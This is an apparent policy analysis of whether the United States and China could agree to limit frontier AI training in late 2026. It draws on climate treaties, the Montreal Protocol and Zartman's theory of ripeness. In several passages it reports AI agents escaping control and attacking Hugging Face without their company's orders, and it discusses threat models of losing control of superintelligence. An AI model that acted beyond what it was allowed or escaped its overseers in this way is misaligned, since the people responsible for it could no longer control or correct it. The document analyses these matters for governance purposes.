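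The warnings did not lead to the limit that Amodei wanted. Ten days before the state visit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* that experts expected no such agreement and that both leaders seemed uninterested in one. No agreement followed. In November, Trump was still arguing that rules could slow innovation, and with its new chip controls the United States was treating China as a rival to hold back. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) described an industry that was increasingly alarmed but struggling to turn its warnings into action.

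Part of the reason may be who gave the warnings. An official could suspect that Amodei and Altman wanted a slowdown to protect their companies' lead, and Millar finds their statements full of contradictions because both companies kept building the systems they warned about. Governments also need time to respond, and the two summits came within four months of the attack on Hugging Face. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

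The experiments suggest another reason. The incidents gave people good evidence that models can escape and do harm, but no evidence of how capable a model must be before nobody can stop it. If Barrett and Dannenberg's results apply, we would expect roughly this response, with governments talking and promising more but not agreeing to a binding limit.

The case for waiting until a crisis makes agreement easier has not been fully tested, because no AI incident in 2026 was a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. But escaping models and alarmed chief executives did not lead to a training limit, so anyone who thought they would be enough should now expect that it would take something worse.

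### Evidence that arrives too late

Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the main disputes will not be settled in time. Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. The figure is deliberately imprecise and reflects how many basic questions about AI safety remain open. Irving thinks actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and favours a pause now.

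A government can reach the same conclusion without accepting the 50 per cent estimate. In the earlier example, where nobody can undo a release but the government can lift a ban, banning first is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 6 per cent. But that threshold assumes the government learns after a year whether the models are dangerous. If Irving is right that nobody will learn this in time, the government may never have grounds to lift the ban, and it would lose the whole benefit of the models if they are harmless. A ban is then better only if the chance of danger is above 40 per cent. Irving's estimate is above that, but someone who put the risk at 20 per cent could reasonably refuse a pause with no clear way to end it.

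Barnett doubts that evidence will arrive in time because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off catastrophic development on its own. Governments may recognise such a threshold only after passing it. The most convincing proof that developers can build a catastrophically dangerous model would be the model itself, so they may have to create the danger to demonstrate it.

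Smaller tests can reveal some dangers earlier, as UK AISI's simulated networks do. Barnett recommends that governments protect employees who speak out, consider placing permanent inspectors inside companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. These measures would make waiting less risky but not safe, because existing tests often miss important abilities and nobody can reliably translate a test score into a level of risk.

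### Clearer danger, clearer power

Evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is useful to an army or a spy agency. For example, a government could see a model that breaks into UK AISI's hardest test network for $168 as a reason to restrict such models, or as a reason to get a better one before its rival does. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says stronger regulation is urgent but the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

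New evidence can make a country more or less willing to sign a deal, as the bet from the discussion of who will lead shows. A country with a 60 per cent chance of leading expected to gain 4 from a race, so it refused a deal worth 0. If it then learns that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it 200, its expected result falls to about −16, and it signs. But if the same evidence also shows that leading is worth 180 rather than 60, the country expects to gain about 48 and refuses again. If trailing turns out to be three times as bad too, it expects to lose about 9 and signs.

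Evidence that developers cannot control their models should therefore help negotiators more than evidence that the models are powerful. A general can use a powerful hacking tool, but has much less use for one that may attack unintended targets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without the company's orders, so the incident gave even the leader in AI a reason to worry. But it also showed how well the agents could hack, and a confident government may conclude that it needs better controls on its own models rather than a treaty.

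## What does climate policy show about waiting for clearer risks?

Governments have negotiated about frontier AI for only three years, which is too short to see how they respond as evidence builds up. Climate negotiations have a much longer record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that summarises the research for governments, published its first assessment in 1990 and has grown more confident in its findings since then. If clearer risks produce agreement, climate treaties should have grown stronger over the same period.

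### Six assessments and four agreements

In 1990 the IPCC thought unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was "not likely for a decade or more", as quoted in Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). The IPCC later defined "likely" as a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" as at least 90 and "extremely likely" as at least 95.

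| IPCC assessment | Human influence on the climate | Fossil CO2 that year, in billion tonnes | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not yet clearly detected | About 23 | 1992 convention: a loose aim for industrialised countries |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | About 23 | Kyoto, 1997: binding targets for industrialised countries |
| 2001 | "Likely" the main cause of recent warming | About 26 | The United States rejected Kyoto, which took effect without it in 2005 |
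| 2007 | "Very likely" the main cause | About 31 | Copenhagen, 2009: voluntary pledges and no treaty |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" the main cause | About 35 | Paris, 2015: almost every country set its own target |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | About 37 | Annual talks, which failed to reach an overall agreement in 2026 |

Fossil CO2 emissions were about two-thirds higher in 2026 than in 1990, at 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That was slightly less than in 2025, partly because the Iran war disrupted oil supplies. Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) notes that total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, should still set a record in 2026.

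Clearer science helped climate negotiations. The IPCC (2007) describes its 1995 assessment as a key input to the Kyoto negotiations. But Kyoto, the agreement with the strictest legal duties, came when scientists could only just discern human influence on the climate, and later agreements imposed weaker duties despite stronger evidence. Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Paris obliges countries to submit targets but not to meet them. This weaker obligation allowed Paris to bring in China, India and nearly every other country, so clearer science may have helped to widen participation without making countries' obligations stricter.

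### What the US Senate objected to

According to the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution on 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol. The text published by the US Congress opposed any treaty that would set new emissions limits for industrialised countries without limiting developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Protocol set no emissions limits for China or India, so President Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it.

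Robert Byrd, the resolution's main sponsor, accepted in a statement in the Congressional Record that the world faced a "looming threat" but worried that the treaty would hurt American industry without dealing with the threat. Better evidence of warming could not resolve his objection, because it was about who would pay, not about the science. Twelve years and two IPCC assessments later, the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* still urged American negotiators to apply the same two conditions.

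The November 2026 talks in Antalya, Turkey, broke down over a similar question. More than 130 parties rejected a closing text that did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, while a group led by Saudi Arabia that included Russia blocked any such mention, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. In both accounts, the parties fought over who would have to give up what. The United States had already left the Paris Agreement in January and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

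The treaties may still have helped. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's annual report. Cheaper clean energy and slower construction in China explain some of the slowdown. The Paris Agreement's contribution is uncertain because nobody can observe how emissions would have grown without it.

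### What countries built while they waited

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) used the idea of increasing returns to argue that industrial economies became tied to fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together. For example, more cars bring more petrol stations and roads, which make cars more useful, and governments set up highway agencies and fuel taxes that depend on people continuing to drive. Unruh called this combination a "techno-institutional complex" and thought it could keep out cleaner technologies even when they had economic advantages. Unruh (2002) concluded that countries might need an outside force to escape it. This conclusion is closer to Chatham House's expectation of a crisis than to the hope that evidence will gradually persuade people.

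Researchers can estimate part of this lock-in by adding up committed emissions, the CO2 that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for a normal lifetime. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) put the total at 658 billion tonnes for everything operating in 2018. Power plants then planned or under construction would add 188 billion. The world could emit only another 580 billion tonnes for a one-in-two chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 420 billion for a two-in-three chance.

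Of the fossil-fuel generating capacity operating in 2018, 49 per cent had started up after 2004, by which time the IPCC had already judged human influence on the climate likely. The average coal plant in China was 11 years old, compared with about 40 in the United States. As the science became clearer, countries were building plants that would make acting on it more expensive.

Owners can prevent committed emissions by closing plants early. The estimate ranges from 226 billion tonnes if plants have short lives and run infrequently to 1,479 billion if they have long lives and run heavily. Power stations and factories account for more than three-quarters of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's value, about $5 trillion of $22 trillion. Retiring them would be expensive but much cheaper than replacing every car and boiler.

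Nevertheless, the UN Environment Programme concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid going well past the 1.5°C warming target, at least temporarily. Even the best remaining path peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C and requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, while current pledges would deliver 11 to 15 per cent. Other targets are still within reach. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A late climate agreement can therefore still prevent a lot of harm, but that may not be true of an AI agreement reached after someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model.

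### Estimates of the cost of delay

Before Kyoto, economists argued about when to cut emissions. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, designed paths in which emissions stay close to business as usual at first and fall sharply later. Such a path can reach the same CO2 concentration as one with earlier cuts, at lower cost. Owners can replace power plants as they wear out instead of scrapping them, engineers have time to develop better technology, and money not spent on cuts now can earn a return. Earlier emissions also give the oceans and forests longer to absorb the gas.

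In *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (1997), Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade replied that this reasoning depends on knowing the safe concentration of CO2. They calculated the cheapest way to stay below different concentration ceilings, measured in parts per million (ppm), when energy systems take 20 or 50 years to change. The air contained 354 ppm of CO2 in 1990 and about 428 ppm in 2026.

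| What planners know about the ceiling | Best cut in emissions by 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 450 ppm | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| It is 550 ppm | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| It is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and they will find out in 2020 | 9–14% | Not estimated |
| The same, but they will find out in 2035 | 21% | Not estimated |

Waiting costs little if planners know that the ceiling on atmospheric CO2 is 550 ppm, but if 550 is only the average of three possible ceilings, they should cut emissions two or three times as much by 2020. Starting early wastes some money if the ceiling turns out to be high. Waiting costs more if it turns out to be low, because planners then have to squeeze decades of change into a few years. The longer they expect to remain uncertain, the more they should cut at the start.

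In this model, it is therefore a mistake to wait for evidence before acting when the danger may turn out to be close and the system is slow to change. But the model assumes a single planner for the whole world, so it can't be used to predict whether rival governments would agree to the cuts.

Wigley and colleagues did not recommend inaction, though Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) complain that many readers took their paper that way despite its warnings. Lecocq and colleagues distinguish taking action from cutting emissions. A government may need to act now, for example by paying for research, so that it can make deeper cuts later. Barnett makes a similar distinction for AI between preparing to enforce a halt and imposing one.

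### Solar power got cheap, but not by itself

The people who expected technology to make emissions cuts cheaper were right. Electricity from large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to a UN Environment Programme summary reproduced in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) on the blog Desdemona Despair. A country that delayed all its cuts until the 2020s could make them much more cheaply than one that started in the 1990s.

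But the price of solar panels fell partly because other countries had not delayed. Panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper each time total production to date has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89 per cent, but production doubles only if someone buys the panels. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000, a German law guaranteed owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the ordinary price of electricity. Chinese factories then expanded to supply the markets these subsidies had created.

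It is uncertain how much solar panel costs would have fallen without subsidies. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) found that research was the largest cause of the fall between 1980 and 2012. After 2001, savings from larger factories became almost as important. Governments that enlarged the market encouraged both, because companies invest more in research and factories when they expect customers. Panels would probably have become cheaper without the subsidies, but much more slowly.

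According to Schwoon and Tol, in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, how technological progress affects the best date for emissions cuts depends on whether the progress comes from research or from use. A government can fund research while it waits, but it can learn from using the technology only once it starts making cuts.

With AI, waiting has mostly made the dangerous activity cheaper, because algorithms have improved. The closest equivalent to solar panels is verification equipment, such as devices that report what a chip is doing without revealing a company's secrets. This equipment could improve a lot in ten years, but like solar panels in the 1990s, it has few natural customers, so it will improve slowly unless governments pay for it.

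### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of governments acting before the science was complete. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring, far more than anyone had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected air currents or the Sun.

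Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Two weeks later, scientists announced results from research flights over Antarctica that pointed strongly to chlorine as the cause of the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because it was still unexplained. They relied instead on the broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone, which most specialists already accepted. The hole may still have alarmed the public and the politicians to whom the negotiators answered.

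Clearer science then led governments to tighten the agreement. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries moved their deadline to 1996. The ozone case therefore offers some support to both sides of the AI dispute, because governments agreed on a modest limit early and accepted a strict one once they knew more.

Three conditions made phasing out CFCs much easier than cutting fossil fuels. A small number of chemical companies, mostly American and European, made most of the world's CFCs. Substitutes were available or expected soon for most uses, and DuPont could expect to sell them. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers instead of taking over the business of those that joined. China and India still held back until 1990, when richer countries set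 up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

The United States also had far more to gain from the Montreal Protocol than from Kyoto. Cass Sunstein compares official and academic estimates for both in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

| Estimated effect on the United States | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if other countries comply | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
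| Kyoto, if other countries comply | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The estimates assign a monetary value to deaths from skin cancer and use an early model of climate damage, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Later studies found much greater harm from warming. But if American officials believed anything close to the earlier estimates, they had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, and little reason to accept Kyoto. The balance of gains and losses explains the different outcomes better than the state of the science does, since the IPCC had already found a discernible human influence on the climate before Kyoto.

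Governments could also detect cheating from a distance by sampling the air, which they can't do for illegal AI training runs. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more CFC-11, a banned chemical, than countries' reports could explain. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

### Which features carry over to AI?

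| | CFCs in 1987 | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of change** | Decades | Decades | Months to a few years |
| **Key actors** | A few governments and companies | Almost every country | Two governments and a few companies |
| **Visibility of harm** | A measurable hole in the ozone layer | Gradual warming and worse weather | Escapes and hacking, but perhaps no warning before the worst harm |
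| **Substitute** | Other chemicals | Clean energy, once expensive and now often cheap | Existing models for ordinary users, but nothing equal for a state seeking an advantage |
| **Gain from not joining** | Limited, because of trade bans | Cheaper energy for a time | Possibly lasting economic and military power |

The most encouraging similarity between AI and CFCs is that both involve only a few key actors. The United States and China could restrict most frontier training without first persuading the governments that have blocked climate texts. They could also withhold advanced chips from countries that don't join an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol's members withheld CFCs from non-members.

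Climate policy is a poor guide to how long governments can wait on AI, because AI changes faster. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the first report of the ozone hole, which is quick for a treaty. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about 200-fold, at the middle estimate of algorithmic progress.

The most discouraging difference is that countries may fear a rival with more advanced AI will become too powerful to resist, whereas a country that burns coal while others stop gains only some money. Countries can even profit by moving first on clean energy. The Global Carbon Project finds that half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China, which also sells much of the equipment. A country that was alone in stopping the training of frontier models would have nothing similar to sell, and might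 strengthen its rival.

Harm from AI may be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change, which could help cooperation. People blame storms on many things besides emissions, while nobody disputes which company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But governments had decades of CO2 measurements to warn them before the worst effects of climate change, and cooperation on AI could be harder if they don't get a similarly long record.

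The climate record is quite strong evidence against expecting scientific consensus alone to produce a strict AI treaty. Governments had one of the most thorough scientific assessments ever attempted and still disagreed over costs and fairness, which evidence of danger did not settle. The record is much weaker evidence against Chatham House's argument, which depends on a sudden crisis that leaves governments worse off doing nothing than cooperating. Warming has produced many disasters, but none has had that effect on all the main emitters at once.

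Climate policy also gives uneven support to people who want early limits on AI. The research on delay and the history of solar power make a good case for early funding of the means to restrain AI, because those means take time to develop and may not appear on their own. The 1992 convention shows that signing an agreement early does not ensure deep emissions cuts later. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can limit a profitable technology before they understand all of its effects, but its members had substitutes to sell and little fear that a cheater would come to dominate them. An AI limit would need inspections and penalties strong enough to make up for lacking both advantages.

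## Are the United States and China ready to negotiate?

Climate negotiators had plenty of evidence of danger and still disagreed about who should pay. Mediators who work on wars often find that even a good proposal fails until both sides see carrying on as before as hopeless and painful. The political scientist I. William Zartman developed this idea into a theory of ripeness, the condition in which the parties to a conflict are ready to start serious talks.

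### What makes a conflict ripe

*Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) gives two conditions for parties to be ready to negotiate. First, they must see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock in which neither side expects to win and both are suffering too much to continue. They need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. Second, they must see a way out. Each must believe that a negotiated settlement is possible and that the other is willing to look for one, though neither needs a particular settlement in mind.

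An earlier version of the theory also required each side to have a valid spokesman, a leader who can speak for that side and make it comply. Zartman dropped this requirement from the definition because it concerns how a side is organised rather than what it perceives, but he still thinks productive talks need such leaders.

El Salvador's civil war is a clear example. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and fought their way into the capital. They did not set off a popular uprising, but the army could not protect the country's elites or crush the rebellion. The UN mediator Álvaro de Soto thought the offensive showed both sides that they could not win by force. The government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

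Whether a stalemate exists depends on what leaders believe. If a general who is losing badly thinks one more offensive will win the war, the conflict is not ripe for negotiation, whatever outsiders can see. Leaders may also negotiate because of pain they expect in the future. In South Africa, the government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because both saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties so far. That case is relevant to AI because most of the harm people fear from it has not happened.

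Ripeness makes serious talks possible but does not guarantee a deal. The parties or a mediator still have to act on the opportunity, which can pass if one side starts to hope for victory again. Governments also hold talks for other reasons, such as gaining time to rearm or satisfying outside pressure, so a meeting does not prove ripeness.

### Can anyone recognise ripeness beforehand?

The psychologist Dean Pruitt revised the theory to look at each side separately. In his readiness theory, how ready a party is to negotiate depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism about what talks could achieve. More of one can partly make up for less of the other. Pruitt also applied the idea to the whole negotiation, because a party that loses its motivation halfway through may walk out.

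Zartman agrees that pain alone rarely produces a lasting settlement. During the talks, negotiators also have to create a "mutually enticing opportunity", a future that both sides find more attractive than the conflict. Such an opportunity might start talks without a stalemate, but Zartman found few examples. One was the Madrid talks on the Middle East in the early 1990s.

Marieke Kleiboer, who studied international mediation, was among the critics who called the theory circular. An observer can call a conflict ripe if talks succeed and unripe if they fail. Zartman replies that researchers can look for a perceived stalemate and a way out before they know how the talks will end. That answers the charge, but he concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. And some of his best evidence comes from memoirs that mediators wrote after succeeding.

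Ripeness is harder to judge at the time than in hindsight. In June 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade and concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough danger for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading. *Is Timing Everything?*, a thesis on four African peace processes, finds theories of ripeness and readiness useful mainly in hindsight.

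Mediators still have to decide when to begin, and *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a United States Institute of Peace handbook by Zartman and de Soto, gives five steps for doing so. In his 2000 essay, Zartman looks for leaders who say they are in pain and cannot escalate further, and for facts that support those statements, such as casualties and costs. The last column of the table adapts this test to AI.

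| Condition | Evidence in a war | Comparable evidence in the AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can win | Offensives fail and commanders admit it | Officials stop expecting a lasting lead, even with more chips |
| Continuing hurts both | Heavy casualties, and leaders who say they cannot go on | Leaders give accidents or costs as their reason to stop racing |
| There is a way out | Each side says the other would keep a deal | Each government names a limit it would accept if the other did |
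| Leaders can commit their side | Troops obey a ceasefire | Companies stop a training run when their government orders it |

### A race that still pays

A war harms both sides every day, but participants in the AI race benefit while it continues. The race is expensive, but companies earn money from each new model and armies get better tools. Two developers with equally good models are also not in a stalemate, where extra effort would achieve nothing. More chips and better methods have kept producing stronger models, so both developers can release better ones next year, and each can hope to pull ahead.

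Most of the pain is also still only expected. The models that escaped in 2026 harmed companies, but neither government suffered anything it would regard as a defeat. South Africa's leaders acted before disaster came because they believed it would. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts agree that runaway AI would threaten both countries but disagree about how likely it is. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks aggressive joint action is very difficult because both governments value AI as a way to compete.

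More pain might not help, because a party under pressure often thinks worse of its opponent and resists harder. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Zartman cites research suggesting that talks were impossible while Iran's leaders felt pressured.

American chip controls may be having a similar effect on China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to develop their own, AsiaOne reports, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China has responded to pressure by trying to do without American chips, though it might have wanted to do so anyway.

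### Could the threat of sabotage create a stalemate?

Some people think the AI rivalry is already closer to a deadlock than it looks. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if a country tried to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work, its rivals would fear permanent domination and sabotage the project before it succeeded.

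Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. A government worried about a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. A government that expected these responses would see little point in rushing to build superintelligence. The three proposed that rivals reduce the danger of a wider war by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

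Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney disagreed in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but it is not obvious when an AI project becomes intolerable, and spies might not notice when it does. Sabotage might also only delay the project. If a rival had an even chance of noticing in time, and then an even chance of stopping the project, the project would survive three times out of four, and an ambitious government might accept those odds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, because a government relying on sabotage has to strike first, while a nuclear power can wait to be attacked before it retaliates.

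Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the proposal, arguing that deterrence does not require perfect information. That is a fair reply, because a government may hold back if it merely fears an attack. But the conflict cannot be ripe unless leaders feel that fear, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly accepted that the other could stop it from building superintelligence. Even if both did, they might be comfortable developing AI up to the point where sabotage became likely, in which case the stalemate would not hurt enough to give either side much reason to negotiate.

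### Is the race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also starts from the fear of a rival's superintelligence, but it treats a pre-emptive attack as a reason for an agreement, not a substitute for one. It accepts for the sake of argument the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

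If both assumptions are true, a country that races faces three dangers. First, its rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries falling behind regularly turned to military conflict. Second, a system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Third, if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

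Secrecy would not solve the first problem. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep up, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack. It might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and call it a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table lists the payoffs in an order that contradicts their text, so these figures follow the text.)

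With those payoffs, a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is above one in nine, so even quite weak inspections would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone.

| Value of racing while the other holds back | Chance of the other's restraint needed to hold back |
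|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that winning alone is worth little, but leaders may not agree. According to ABC News, Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins", which sounds more like the last row than the first. He may be wrong, but the conflict will not be ripe for negotiation while he believes this.

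Katzke and Futerman also show how inspections could persuade a country not to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, they would decide not to.

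This way out depends on each side being able to observe the other's project. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres. They add that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips, and developers are making progress on both. If leaders took many years to recognise a trust dilemma, they might then no longer be able to reassure each other.

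Zartman (2007) writes in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* that a hurting stalemate turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and a crash is the worst result for both. Each driver still hopes the other will swerve, so they have to bargain over who gives way, whereas in a trust dilemma the two sides mainly need reassurance. If leaders came to fear an AI catastrophe but still valued a lead, they would probably be playing chicken, and a treaty would need agreed concessions as well as good inspections.

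### The signals of late 2026

American officials still expected to win the rivalry with China. On 20 November, just after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. It was one of the few times a senior official described harm the rivalry was already doing to the United States, but he treated that harm as a reason to stay ahead.

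It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders expected. They spoke more favourably about limits, but a country with far less computing power has reason to want limits on the leading country whether or not it thinks it can catch up. At the White House in September, Xi said that people must always keep AI under control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump posted the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi's remark shows concern, but does not suggest that China found the race too painful to continue.

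Companies expressed the strongest alarm, but some of the people building AI did not feel free to leave a race they thought was too dangerous. Altman wrote in September that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Even when Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

Both governments saw a way to cooperate on smaller matters. China called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰网) reports in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Bessent put the two countries' common goals above their competing interests in his November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China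 explore alert system for AI safety* that some experts thought cooperation was possible on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

BigGo Finance reports that on the day Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, he also said he opposed strong rules meant to control or suppress AI and would not allow them. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that an offer to limit training would get nothing in return.

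Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026, and both could open negotiations and direct their officials. Xi could probably also make a long-term promise that Chinese agencies and companies would keep. Trump would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a later president could abandon anything less formal. In a recent domestic example, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The administration was also divided. Bessent had voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played this down in November.

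By Zartman's test, the rivalry was not ripe for a training limit in late 2026. Leaders who could start talks were in place, but both sides still had something to gain from racing, neither leader described the race as unbearable, and the American president rejected the most obvious way out. The incident channel and the military norm don't contradict this, because they required so little of either country. They fit Pruitt's theory well, since both governments had a little motivation and some optimism, and took small steps.

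The return of official talks is also weak evidence that the two countries are ready to negotiate. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that talks would help Washington learn about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to meet, but it applies equally to a government that intends to win the AI race.

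### Waiting or ripening?

People who believe in ripeness disagree about what to do before a conflict is ripe. Marrack Goulding, a senior official at the UN, advised it in 1997 to spend its scarce resources only where a good result was likely. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola, Cuba and South Africa in the 1980s, thought a mediator had plenty to do even in an unripe conflict. He stayed in touch with the parties for years and quickly brought them together after battles in 1987 and 1988 ended in a draw. In December 1988 they agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and South African troops would leave Namibia.

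Crocker could wait because the troops could still go home after seven more years of war. A limit on AI training might no longer be workable after a delay that long, because inspectors could lose track of the chips.

Zartman calls Crocker's approach "positioning." It includes agreeing on basic principles, deciding who must take part, setting aside disputes that nobody can resolve yet, and building support within each country. Camp and Bachman suggested similar work on AI in April 2025, including official talks on military uses, a leaders' summit and more scientists in unofficial meetings. By late 2026 the two governments had done part of this. Positioning for a training limit would also mean writing inspection rules and testing chip monitors before either government wants to sign. In Zartman's experience, parties in a ripe moment tend to take up proposals that have existed for years.

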